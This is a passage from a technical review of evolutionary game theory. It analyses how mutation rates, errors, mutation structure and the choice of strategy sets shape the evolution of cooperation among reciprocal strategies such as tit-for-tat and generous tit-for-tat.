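They used the ten-round game described above with a TFT cost of 0.8 per ten rounds, so two TFT players earn 29.2 each, while two ALLC players earn 30 each. Their mutation rate is the probability that a copy becomes one particular other strategy, so with three strategies, a rate of 0.05 means that one copy in ten mutates. In the standard replicator-mutator equation, the mixed rest point is unstable below a rate of about 0.0016 and stable above it. At about 0.005, the stable point near ALLD meets a saddle and both disappear, leaving the mixed rest point as the only attractor.

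At a rate of 0.05, an infinite population would therefore stop oscillating, but simulated populations of 10,000 kept oscillating under all four updating rules that Bladon and colleagues tried.

To explain this, they wrote the number n_i of players using strategy i as

n_i/N = x_i + ξ_i/√N,

where x_i follows the deterministic equation and ξ_i is the random deviation from it. They put this into the equation for the probability of each composition and sorted the terms by powers of N. The largest terms give back the deterministic equation. The next largest give an equation for the deviations near a rest point:

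dξ/dt = Jξ + η.

Here J is the Jacobian at the rest point, and η is random noise whose strength depends on how often players of each type replace one another. Without noise, a population near the rest point would spiral into it, but random replacements keep starting new oscillations before the old ones die away. These oscillations have a typical frequency but are not strictly periodic.

The expansion predicts how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. With 12,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, it predicts a sharp peak at a frequency of about 0.05 radians per unit of time, or one cycle every 126 units. The average of about 10,000 simulation runs matched this prediction almost perfectly.

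The amplitude shrinks as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of players halves it. It also depends on how quickly the deterministic oscillations die away. Near a Hopf bifurcation they hardly die away, and noise can produce very large swings. Bladon and colleagues estimate that in populations of up to about 10,000, the swings can be as large as the strategies' average shares. The Fermi rule produced larger and faster cycles than the other three rules at the same settings because it was closest to its bifurcation. An observer who watched for less than one cycle could easily mistake a temporary abundance of ALLC for a lasting state.

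The same analysis suggests that GTFT populations do not cycle in this way. At μ = 0.01 in the running example, the eigenvalues at the cooperative stable point are −0.050 ± 0.039i. A deviation from this point shrinks by a factor of about 3,000 in the time one cycle would take, so noise can do little to sustain cycles.

### A symmetry between cooperators and defectors

Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, left out the cost of retaliation and let players make mistakes with a small probability e. They found that the replicator equation then stays the same if ALLC and ALLD are swapped and time is reversed.

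The symmetry is easiest to see when mistakes are very rare. Let K be the cooperation rate of the population, and let x and z be the shares of ALLD and ALLC as before. The average payoff is (1 − c)K, and the payoffs in the table give

lead of ALLC over the average = (1 − c)(1 − K) − x,
lead of ALLD over the average = z − (1 − c)K.

Swapping the shares of ALLC and ALLD turns K into 1 − K, because TFT players return whatever they receive and half of the moves between two TFT players are cooperative. The lead of ALLD in the new population is x − (1 − c)(1 − K), which is the negative of ALLC's lead in the original population. Reversing a population's history in time and swapping the labels of ALLC and ALLD therefore gives another possible history of the same game.

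Every rest point therefore has a mirror image, and if one of the pair attracts nearby populations, the other repels them. The single interior rest point is its own mirror image, so ALLC and ALLD are equally common there and exactly half of all moves are cooperative. For the same reason, the point can neither attract nor repel from all sides. At c = 0.7 and e = 0.01, ALLC and ALLD each make up about 14 per cent of the population at this point, and one circuit around it takes about 65 units of time.

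Mutation breaks the symmetry. Baek and colleagues let each copy mutate with a small probability μ and calculated how far the rest point moves. It shifts towards more ALLC and less ALLD if

c < (1 − 2e)/3,

and the other way if c is larger. The reason for the one third is that TFT's share at the rest point is close to c. When c is below a third, mutation adds TFT players on balance. They hold down the defectors, and this benefits ALLC.

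The shift is very small. At c = 0.2, e = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, ALLC gains 0.025 percentage points on a share of about 40 per cent, and ALLD loses the same amount. At c = 0.7, mutation slightly favours ALLD instead. Baek and colleagues' result therefore concerns which of two nearly equal strategies ranks higher, and mutation hardly changes the amount of cooperation at this point.

Mutation has a larger effect on where the population goes. It turns the endless circling into an inward spiral for every cost c at which the rest point exists. It can also remove the stable point near ALLD. At c = 0.3 and e = 0.01, this is estimated to happen when μ exceeds about 0.0018.

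The inward spiral is extremely slow when mutation is rare. For c = 0.7, e = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, the population's distance from the rest point takes about 24,000 units of time, or some 380 circuits, to shrink by a factor of 2.72 (Euler's number). According to the analysis by Bladon and colleagues, noise in a finite population should sustain large cycles around a rest point of this kind. Such a population would lack the exact symmetry, however. Baek and colleagues looked for it under the Moran process and did not find it.

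They also solved the equation numerically for a grid of starting compositions. At costs up to about 0.8, every population reached the mixed rest point on average, while at higher costs some ended at ALLD. The boundary at 0.8 is probably due to the choice of grid, in which TFT always made up at least 10 per cent of the starting population. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, TFT needs about 8 per cent of the population to displace defectors at c = 0.8 and 18 per cent at c = 0.9. At lower costs ALLD can still win, but only from starting points with fewer TFT players than the grid included.

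### The TFT and GTFT triangles compared

The table compares GTFT in the running example with two versions of TFT in the endless game, all at the same cost of cooperation, c = 0.7. One TFT column is for a retaliation cost of 0.01, and the other is for mistakes in 1 per cent of moves. All entries describe deterministic equations.

| | GTFT | TFT with a cost | TFT with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share needed to displace ALLD | 26% | 3% | 5% |
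| Contest with ALLC alone | Neutral | ALLC wins | Both persist, with 95% ALLC |
| Interior rest point without mutation | None | One, unstable | One, circled forever |
| Outcomes with a little mutation | Defection or nearly full cooperation | Defection, and a cycle or mixture at suitable rates | Defection or a mixture with half the moves cooperative |
| Effect of more uniform mutation | Removes the defectors' stable point | Turns cycles into a mixture, and can remove the defectors' stable point | Speeds up the inward spiral, and can remove the defectors' stable point |

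Without a cost or mistakes, TFT in a ten-round game belongs in the same category as GTFT. Even in an endless game, the edge between TFT and ALLC is neutral under these conditions. The test that ruled out cycles for GTFT under uniform mutation also rules them out for this version of TFT, because the test also works at q = 0.

Conversely, GTFT can lose its stability if it has to pay for keeping track of its partners. With a cost v, the trace of the Jacobian at an interior rest point becomes

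v[1/(1 − q) − y] + μ[2 − (1/x + α/y + γ/z)/3],

with α and γ as in the earlier test. The second term is negative for q up to one half, and without a cost it is the only one. The first term is positive, so it pushes the population outwards. At v = 0.01 in the running example, the two terms cancel at a mutation rate of about 0.00016, where the population is 78 per cent GTFT, 20 per cent ALLC and less than 2 per cent ALLD. Above that rate, nearby populations spiral into this mixture, and below it they spiral away.

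## Errors, biased mutation and the choice of strategies

Generous tit-for-tat forgives because players make mistakes, but players in the triangle simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues never do. These players can also switch to any of the three strategies, and no others. Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower the amount of cooperation that evolves, sometimes drastically.

### What errors do to GTFT and ALLC

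Suppose each intended move fails with a small probability ε, whether the player meant to cooperate or to defect. A strategy (p, q) then behaves like (p + ε(1 − 2p), q + ε(1 − 2q)), and these values can go straight into the formula for the cooperation rate. If ε is much smaller than q, the results are approximately:

| Pairing | Cooperation rate of the player named first |
|---|---|
| ALLC against anyone | 1 − ε |
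| GTFT against ALLC | 1 − (2 − q)ε |
| GTFT against GTFT | 1 − ε/q |

Against ALLC, a GTFT player defects by mistake at rate ε and also retaliates against most of its partner's mistakes. Between two GTFT players, each mistake sets off a run of retaliation, so defections are 1/q times as frequent as mistakes.

Putting these rates into the payoffs of a population without defectors gives ALLC a lead over GTFT of

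f_C − f_G = ε(1 − q)[y(1 − q − c)/q − cz].

The term with y comes from meetings with GTFT players, where an ALLC player ends the retaliation that a second GTFT player would prolong. The term with z comes from meetings with ALLC players, who never retaliate, so a player who punishes their mistakes saves c and loses nothing.

In the running example, ALLC's lead over GTFT is 0.9ε(2y − 0.7z), which is positive until ALLC makes up 74 per cent of the population and negative after that. Errors therefore replace the neutral edge with a stable mixture of 74 per cent ALLC and 26 per cent GTFT. Setting the bracket to zero gives the invasion-barrier equation again, with ALLC in place of ALLD, so the share of GTFT in this mixture is exactly y*. Without defectors, selection therefore carries the population past 22 per cent ALLC, where defectors can invade, to 74 per cent, where they can win outright.

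Defectors push the other way, because they give GTFT an advantage of c(1 − q)x over ALLC, or 0.63x. At the tolerance threshold the two pushes cancel when

x = ε(1 − c − q)/q,

which is 2ε in the running example. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, 2 per cent defectors are enough to stop ALLC from rising any further.

With moderate mutation (u = 0.025), the cooperative point of the replicator-mutator equation has about 2 per cent ALLD, which gives GTFT an advantage of 0.012 over ALLC. With the mix at 12 per cent ALLC, an error rate of 0.001 gives ALLC an advantage of only 0.0015. At an error rate of 0.01, the full formula gives ALLC an advantage of 0.011, which almost cancels GTFT's.

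### The cooperative point with errors

The replicator equation with errors has an interior rest point. For small ε it lies at 78 per cent GTFT, 2ε ALLD and almost 22 per cent ALLC, which is the tolerance threshold. Without mutation, populations with enough GTFT circle this point forever, as Brandt and Sigmund found in their game when acts of help sometimes failed. Uniform mutation makes the point stable because it makes the trace of the Jacobian there negative.

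The next table gives the cooperative rest point with and without errors, calculated from the exact payoffs. A mutation rate of μ = 0.002 corresponds to u = 0.01.

| Error rate ε | Mutation rate μ | ALLD | GTFT | ALLC | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.8% | 87% | 12% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.9% | 86% | 13% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.3% | 82% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.001 | close to 0 | 0.2% | 78% | 22% | 99% |
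| 0.01 | close to 0 | 1.6% | 79% | 19% | 92% |

In an infinite population, errors move the cooperative equilibrium closer to the tolerance threshold without eliminating it, and defectors keep it there.

A population of 100 is more exposed, because 1.6 per cent of it is only one or two defectors, and chance soon removes them. While there are no defectors, selection favours ALLC. By a rough calculation with β = 10, a single ALLC mutant in a GTFT population grows to 22 players about 5 per cent of the time without errors. An error rate of 0.001 hardly changes this, but a rate of 0.01 raises it to about 13 per cent. Rare mutation is therefore even worse for GTFT when players err, and a steady supply of defectors matters more.

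Tkadlec and colleagues included errors at a rate of 0.001 in their runs with memory-2 strategies, and the hump was still there. This is somewhat reassuring, but that rate is a tenth of the rate at which the effect of errors starts to become comparable to that of mutation in the three-strategy model. The memory-2 players also used deterministic strategies, so none of them forgave at random as GTFT does. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* used a higher error rate, 0.02, and found no benefit from mutation, but cooperation was already high there without mutation. Running the three-strategy simulation with errors in 1 per cent of moves would be a better test than either.

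### When some switches are likelier than others

Uniform mutation, in which any strategy can turn into any other, is convenient, but few real learners or genes would follow it. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared it with a simple alternative, bitwise mutation. They wrote each of eight strategies as three binary digits for the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. With 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, ALLC is 000, TFT is 001 and ALLD is 111. Bitwise mutation can change only one digit at a time.

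With uniform mutation, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. With bitwise mutation, ALLD won at a much lower intensity, probably because TFT differs from ALLC by one digit but from ALLD by two. A population of reciprocators can therefore still drift into unconditional cooperation, but defectors no longer produce reciprocators directly.

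García and Traulsen also point out that, for two strategies and rare mutation, sufficiently lopsided mutation rates can reverse any advantage in the game, though how lopsided they must be depends on the game. In the running example, a population of 100 spends 2,250 times as long at ALLD as at GTFT when mutation is very rare. To equalize the two, switches from ALLD to GTFT would have to be 2,250 times as likely as switches from GTFT to ALLC. At c = 0.5, a ratio of less than three would be enough. The mutation pattern therefore hardly affects the collapse of cooperation at high costs, but at moderate costs it can determine which strategy is more common.

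Tkadlec and colleagues tried one other mutation pattern, in which half of all mutants are defectors, and the hump remained. At the cooperative point, extra defectors partly help cooperation by holding ALLC down. Repeating the earlier small-μ calculation with this pattern gives 9 per cent ALLC at the stable point, compared with 12 per cent under uniform mutation. If half of all mutants were ALLC instead, the figure would be 16 per cent, which is closer to the threshold of 22 per cent and would make a harder test.

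Their pattern also does not address the assumption that García and Traulsen's example calls into question, that a defector can become a reciprocator in one step. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes what can happen when this assumption fails. Reciprocity never arose spontaneously among the simulated robots, whose populations consisted mostly of plain defectors. When the experimenters added one reciprocator per generation on average, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and produced fairly high levels of helping. In the three-strategy model, a mutation rate of u = 0.025 in a population of 100 supplies 0.8 GTFT mutants per generation. The supply of reciprocators at the hump is therefore similar to the supply that sustained reciprocity among the robots, but the model assumes this supply without explaining it.

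### Who profits from mutants

Mutants also change what other players earn. In *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, Spichtig and Egas (2019) distinguish two such effects. The direct effect is what players earn from meeting the mutants themselves, and the indirect effect is what they earn from meeting the mutants' descendants, on which selection has already acted.

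Spichtig and Egas argue that the direct effect normally favours defectors. If mutants are drawn evenly from all possible deterministic strategies, their average behaviour does not depend on what the partner does, so the best reply to them is always to defect. The direct effect can favour cooperation only if mutants tend to reciprocate. Spichtig and Egas think several earlier models, including that of McNamara, Barta and Houston, built in this tendency by using a narrow set of strategies. With broader sets, they expect unconditional defectors to gain most from mutants.

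Spichtig and Egas simulated a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round and an infinite population. In the three-round game, which has 128 deterministic strategies, cooperation was highest at an intermediate mutation rate, somewhere between 0.00001 and 0.01. The population cycled between ALLD and a strategy that cooperates in the first round and defects afterwards. The second strategy invaded by exploiting a minority of players who always defect against ALLD but reward an early act of cooperation, so Spichtig and Egas call the result exploitative cooperation. Mutual cooperation was rarer than if players had moved independently of one another.

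Their test is easy to apply to ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. Against a uniformly chosen mutant, the three earn what they earn at the centre of the triangle, which in the running example is 0.37, 0.18 and −0.03. GTFT would earn more than ALLD only if

c < (1 − q)/(2 + q),

or 0.43 for q = 0.1. At c = 0.7, the direct effect favours defectors, just as Spichtig and Egas predict. It favours them in the full square of reactive strategies too, where ALLD earns 0.5 against a random mutant and GTFT earns 0.12. Yet both sets of strategies produce the hump.

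The objection therefore narrows down the explanation but does not refute Tkadlec and colleagues. At high costs, mutants cannot end defection by immediately giving reciprocators a higher payoff than defectors. The effect is indirect, because GTFT mutants must first accumulate and be copied until they meet one another often enough. Protection against drift depends instead on GTFT's lead over ALLC. The direct effect of uniform mutants on that lead is always positive and equals c(1 − q)/3, or 0.21.

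Without mutation, selection leads to defection in the game of Spichtig and Egas, whereas GTFT is an equilibrium of the other study's endlessly repeated game.

### Mutation triggered by defectors

A mutation pattern can also be designed to protect cooperation. In *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) start with a population of ALLC players and turn one of them into a defector. Each offspring of an ALLC player mutates to a "rescue" strategy with probability μ, but only while defectors are present. They ask how often the population returns to pure ALLC.

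Their main example has 100 players and a benefit five times the cost, so a player pays $3 to give the partner $15. By their formula, a lone defector takes over about 65 per cent of the time without any rescue. Among the 16 deterministic memory-1 strategies, TFT was the best rescuer. It worked best at intermediate mutation rates, because too much mutation left a population of mostly TFT players after the defectors were defeated. TFT also remained the best when mutation started only after the defectors numbered 25, and in that case it was the only strategy that brought the chance of recovery close to one.

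The rescue depends on errors, which let ALLC outcompete TFT. Without them, nothing would displace the TFT rescuers once the defectors had gone. GTFT would be a less effective rescuer because ALLC would not replace it completely. By the formula derived above, ALLC rises only to a share of 1 − y* against GTFT, which is 97 per cent at c = 0.2 and q = 0.1, but 74 per cent at c = 0.7. The same advantage of ALLC that endangers a GTFT population thus restores the ALLC population in the rescue model.

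For infinite populations, Pal and colleagues use the additive replicator-mutator equation with one-way mutation from ALLC to TFT. The rate is constant here and does not depend on defectors. With b = 1, the critical mutation rate is

μ₁ = 1 − √[1 + c²/(1 − c)²] + c²/(1 − c).

All three strategies coexist at a stable point when the mutation rate is below μ₁, and defectors die out once it reaches μ₁. Raising the rate further only converts ALLC into TFT, and no ALLC is left at (1 − c)/2. ALLC is therefore most common at μ₁. For c = 0.2, μ₁ is 0.019 and ALLC reaches 78 per cent. For c = 0.7, μ₁ is 0.095 and ALLC reaches only 21 per cent, so the method is of little use when c is high.

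Mutation in this model never turns defectors into anything else, and TFT faces no invasion barrier. These features make escape from defection much easier than in the GTFT triangle. The model supports the general idea that moderate mutation can be best for cooperation, but it is not independent evidence for the hump.

### The effect of choosing only a few strategies

According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a modeller's choice of strategies can bias the result. For example, two of the three strategies in the set ALLC, TFT and ALLD cooperate fully with themselves, so the population cooperates more than it defects even when selection is very weak. Compared with a set that includes all strategies based on the partner's last move, this small set overestimates cooperation, though the effect is "modest but noticeable". Some strategies that a modeller would normally leave out also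 become common in the larger set. One of them, which cooperates once and then always defects, can be about as abundant as ALLD.

The paper recommends including every strategy that needs the same memory and computation, and letting evolution decide which ones matter. Modellers can then use those results to choose a smaller set for detailed analysis. The paper does not reject three-strategy models, but recommends checking them against a larger, unbiased set. It also recommends that modellers specify the economic interaction behind the payoffs and connect their assumptions to observed behaviour.

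Tkadlec and colleagues largely followed the recommended order, since they simulated the full square before picking three strategies to explain it. Their small set is also only slightly biased by one measure. When everyone chooses at random, its cooperation rate is 0.57, compared with 0.5 in the full square.

Still, the three-strategy model's result for very rare mutation depends heavily on leaving out plain TFT. With the running example's values and no errors, adding TFT as a fourth strategy reduces the time the population spends at all ALLD from 99.95 per cent to about 7 per cent, as calculated from the fixation probabilities. This assumes that two TFT players cooperate with each other. If they cooperate half the time, which is the convention of Tkadlec and colleagues, the population is all ALLD about 18 per cent of the time and all GTFT about 80 per cent of the time.

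TFT matters so much because it takes over a population of defectors far more easily than GTFT does. GTFT can then replace TFT easily or by drift, depending on the convention. Sigmund describes this route from ALLD through TFT to GTFT, which is not possible in the triangle because it leaves out TFT.

Cooperation also collapses under rare mutation in the full square, even though the square contains TFT. This is partly because a random mutant is hardly ever close to TFT. Only one in 400 has both probabilities within 0.05 of TFT's. The collapse in the full square is therefore stronger evidence than the collapse in the triangle, which explains the result only if TFT is absent. A model that represents the square by its four corners and GTFT would have to make TFT mutants suitably rare.

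Larger strategy sets raise another problem. As Tkadlec and colleagues note, Boyd and Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable when several kinds of mutant can appear together, because some mixture of mutants can always undermine the residents. Tkadlec and colleagues reply that this applies to both cooperative and defecting populations, whereas mutation systematically favours cooperation in their simulations. The distinction is fair, but it rests on the strategy sets they simulated, not on a proof covering all strategies.

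### How mutation helps in a punishment game

Mutation can also promote cooperation without reciprocity. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) studies public goods games, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and shared. In the version with punishment, cooperators contribute, defectors do not, and punishers contribute and also pay to fine defectors.

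When mutation is rare, most players end up defecting. Cooperators do better than punishers because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, and once the punishers have gone, defectors do better than cooperators. With enough mutation, cooperators prevail. Mutation keeps bringing back punishers, whose fines make defection unprofitable, and cooperators benefit from the fines without having to punish anyone themselves.

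A short calculation gives the number of punishers needed. In a group of n players, let each contribution cost 1, let the pot be multiplied by M and shared among all n, and let each punisher fine each defector F. A defector saves 1 − M/n and expects to pay F for each punisher among the other n − 1 players. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors if the share of punishers is above

(1 − M/n) / [(n − 1)F].

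With five players, M = 3 and F = 1, the threshold is 10 per cent.

In Spichtig and Egas's terms, this is mainly a direct effect, because it needs only enough mutants at any time, not a growing group of punishers. As in the model of McNamara and colleagues, full cooperation is unstable in this game and needs mutation to support it. Spichtig and Egas consider the result for the punishment game a special case, and would expect mutants to benefit defectors most if the set of strategies were broader. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* raises the related question of whether a model that allows players to punish defectors should also allow them to punish contributors.

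Cooperation can also arise when players are free to stay out of the game. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* reports that at small mutation rates, cooperation is possible only if participation is voluntary, while moderate rates can produce high levels of cooperation even when participation is compulsory. The effect of voluntary participation depends on the mutation pattern. García and Traulsen made abstaining players less likely to mutate to any participating strategy. When selection was strong and these mutations were rare enough, most players abstained, whereas under uniform mutation most became punishers.

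### How often people explore

The hump would matter little for human behaviour if people tried new strategies at rates far below or far above those that produce it. GTFT clearly dominated at two of the eight mutation rates in the triangle simulations, 0.025 and 0.063.

The main experimental evidence comes from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), in which people played a simple game with their neighbours on a lattice. Players changed their choices spontaneously, which corresponds to mutation, more often than many models assume. Tkadlec and colleagues cite this work and a later comparison of lattice experiments, and conclude that human mutation rates are far above the range in which the rare-mutation approximation holds.

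This conclusion rules out very rare mutation, but it does not show that people's mutation rate is in the range where GTFT does well. For 100 players, the rare-mutation approximation already fails at rates of a few in a thousand. A rate far above that could be 0.03, which is in that range, or 0.3, where random choice overwhelms selection.

One analysis of such data suggests that the mutation rate could be high. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* found that players' moves matched the previous move of their most successful neighbour about 75 per cent of the time. If players either copied that neighbour or chose at random between cooperation and defection, half of all moves would have been random, since a random choice matches half the time. That would correspond to u = 0.5, which is far too high for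 GTFT to dominate.

But the figure depends heavily on the assumed rule. The most successful neighbour had almost always defected, so a player who kept defecting would look like an imitator. Another rule the researchers fitted, "moody conditional cooperation", makes each move depend on the player's own last move and on how many neighbours cooperated. Under that rule, some apparently random switches are responses to the neighbours. Players also matched their most successful neighbour more often as the game went on, and the researchers let the share of random decisions change over time, whereas u is constant in the simulations.

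A more basic problem is that these experiments record changes between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next, whereas a mutation in the reciprocity model replaces the whole rule (p, q). A GTFT player often switches between cooperating and defecting without changing strategy. Estimating u would require measuring how often people abandon one rule for another, for example by fitting rules to long repeated games and tracking each person's rule over many opponents.

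Even a measured rate in the range that favours GTFT would not predict what happens in a laboratory. By the earlier rough calculation for the running example, 100 defectors would need thousands of revisions each to reach cooperation at such rates.
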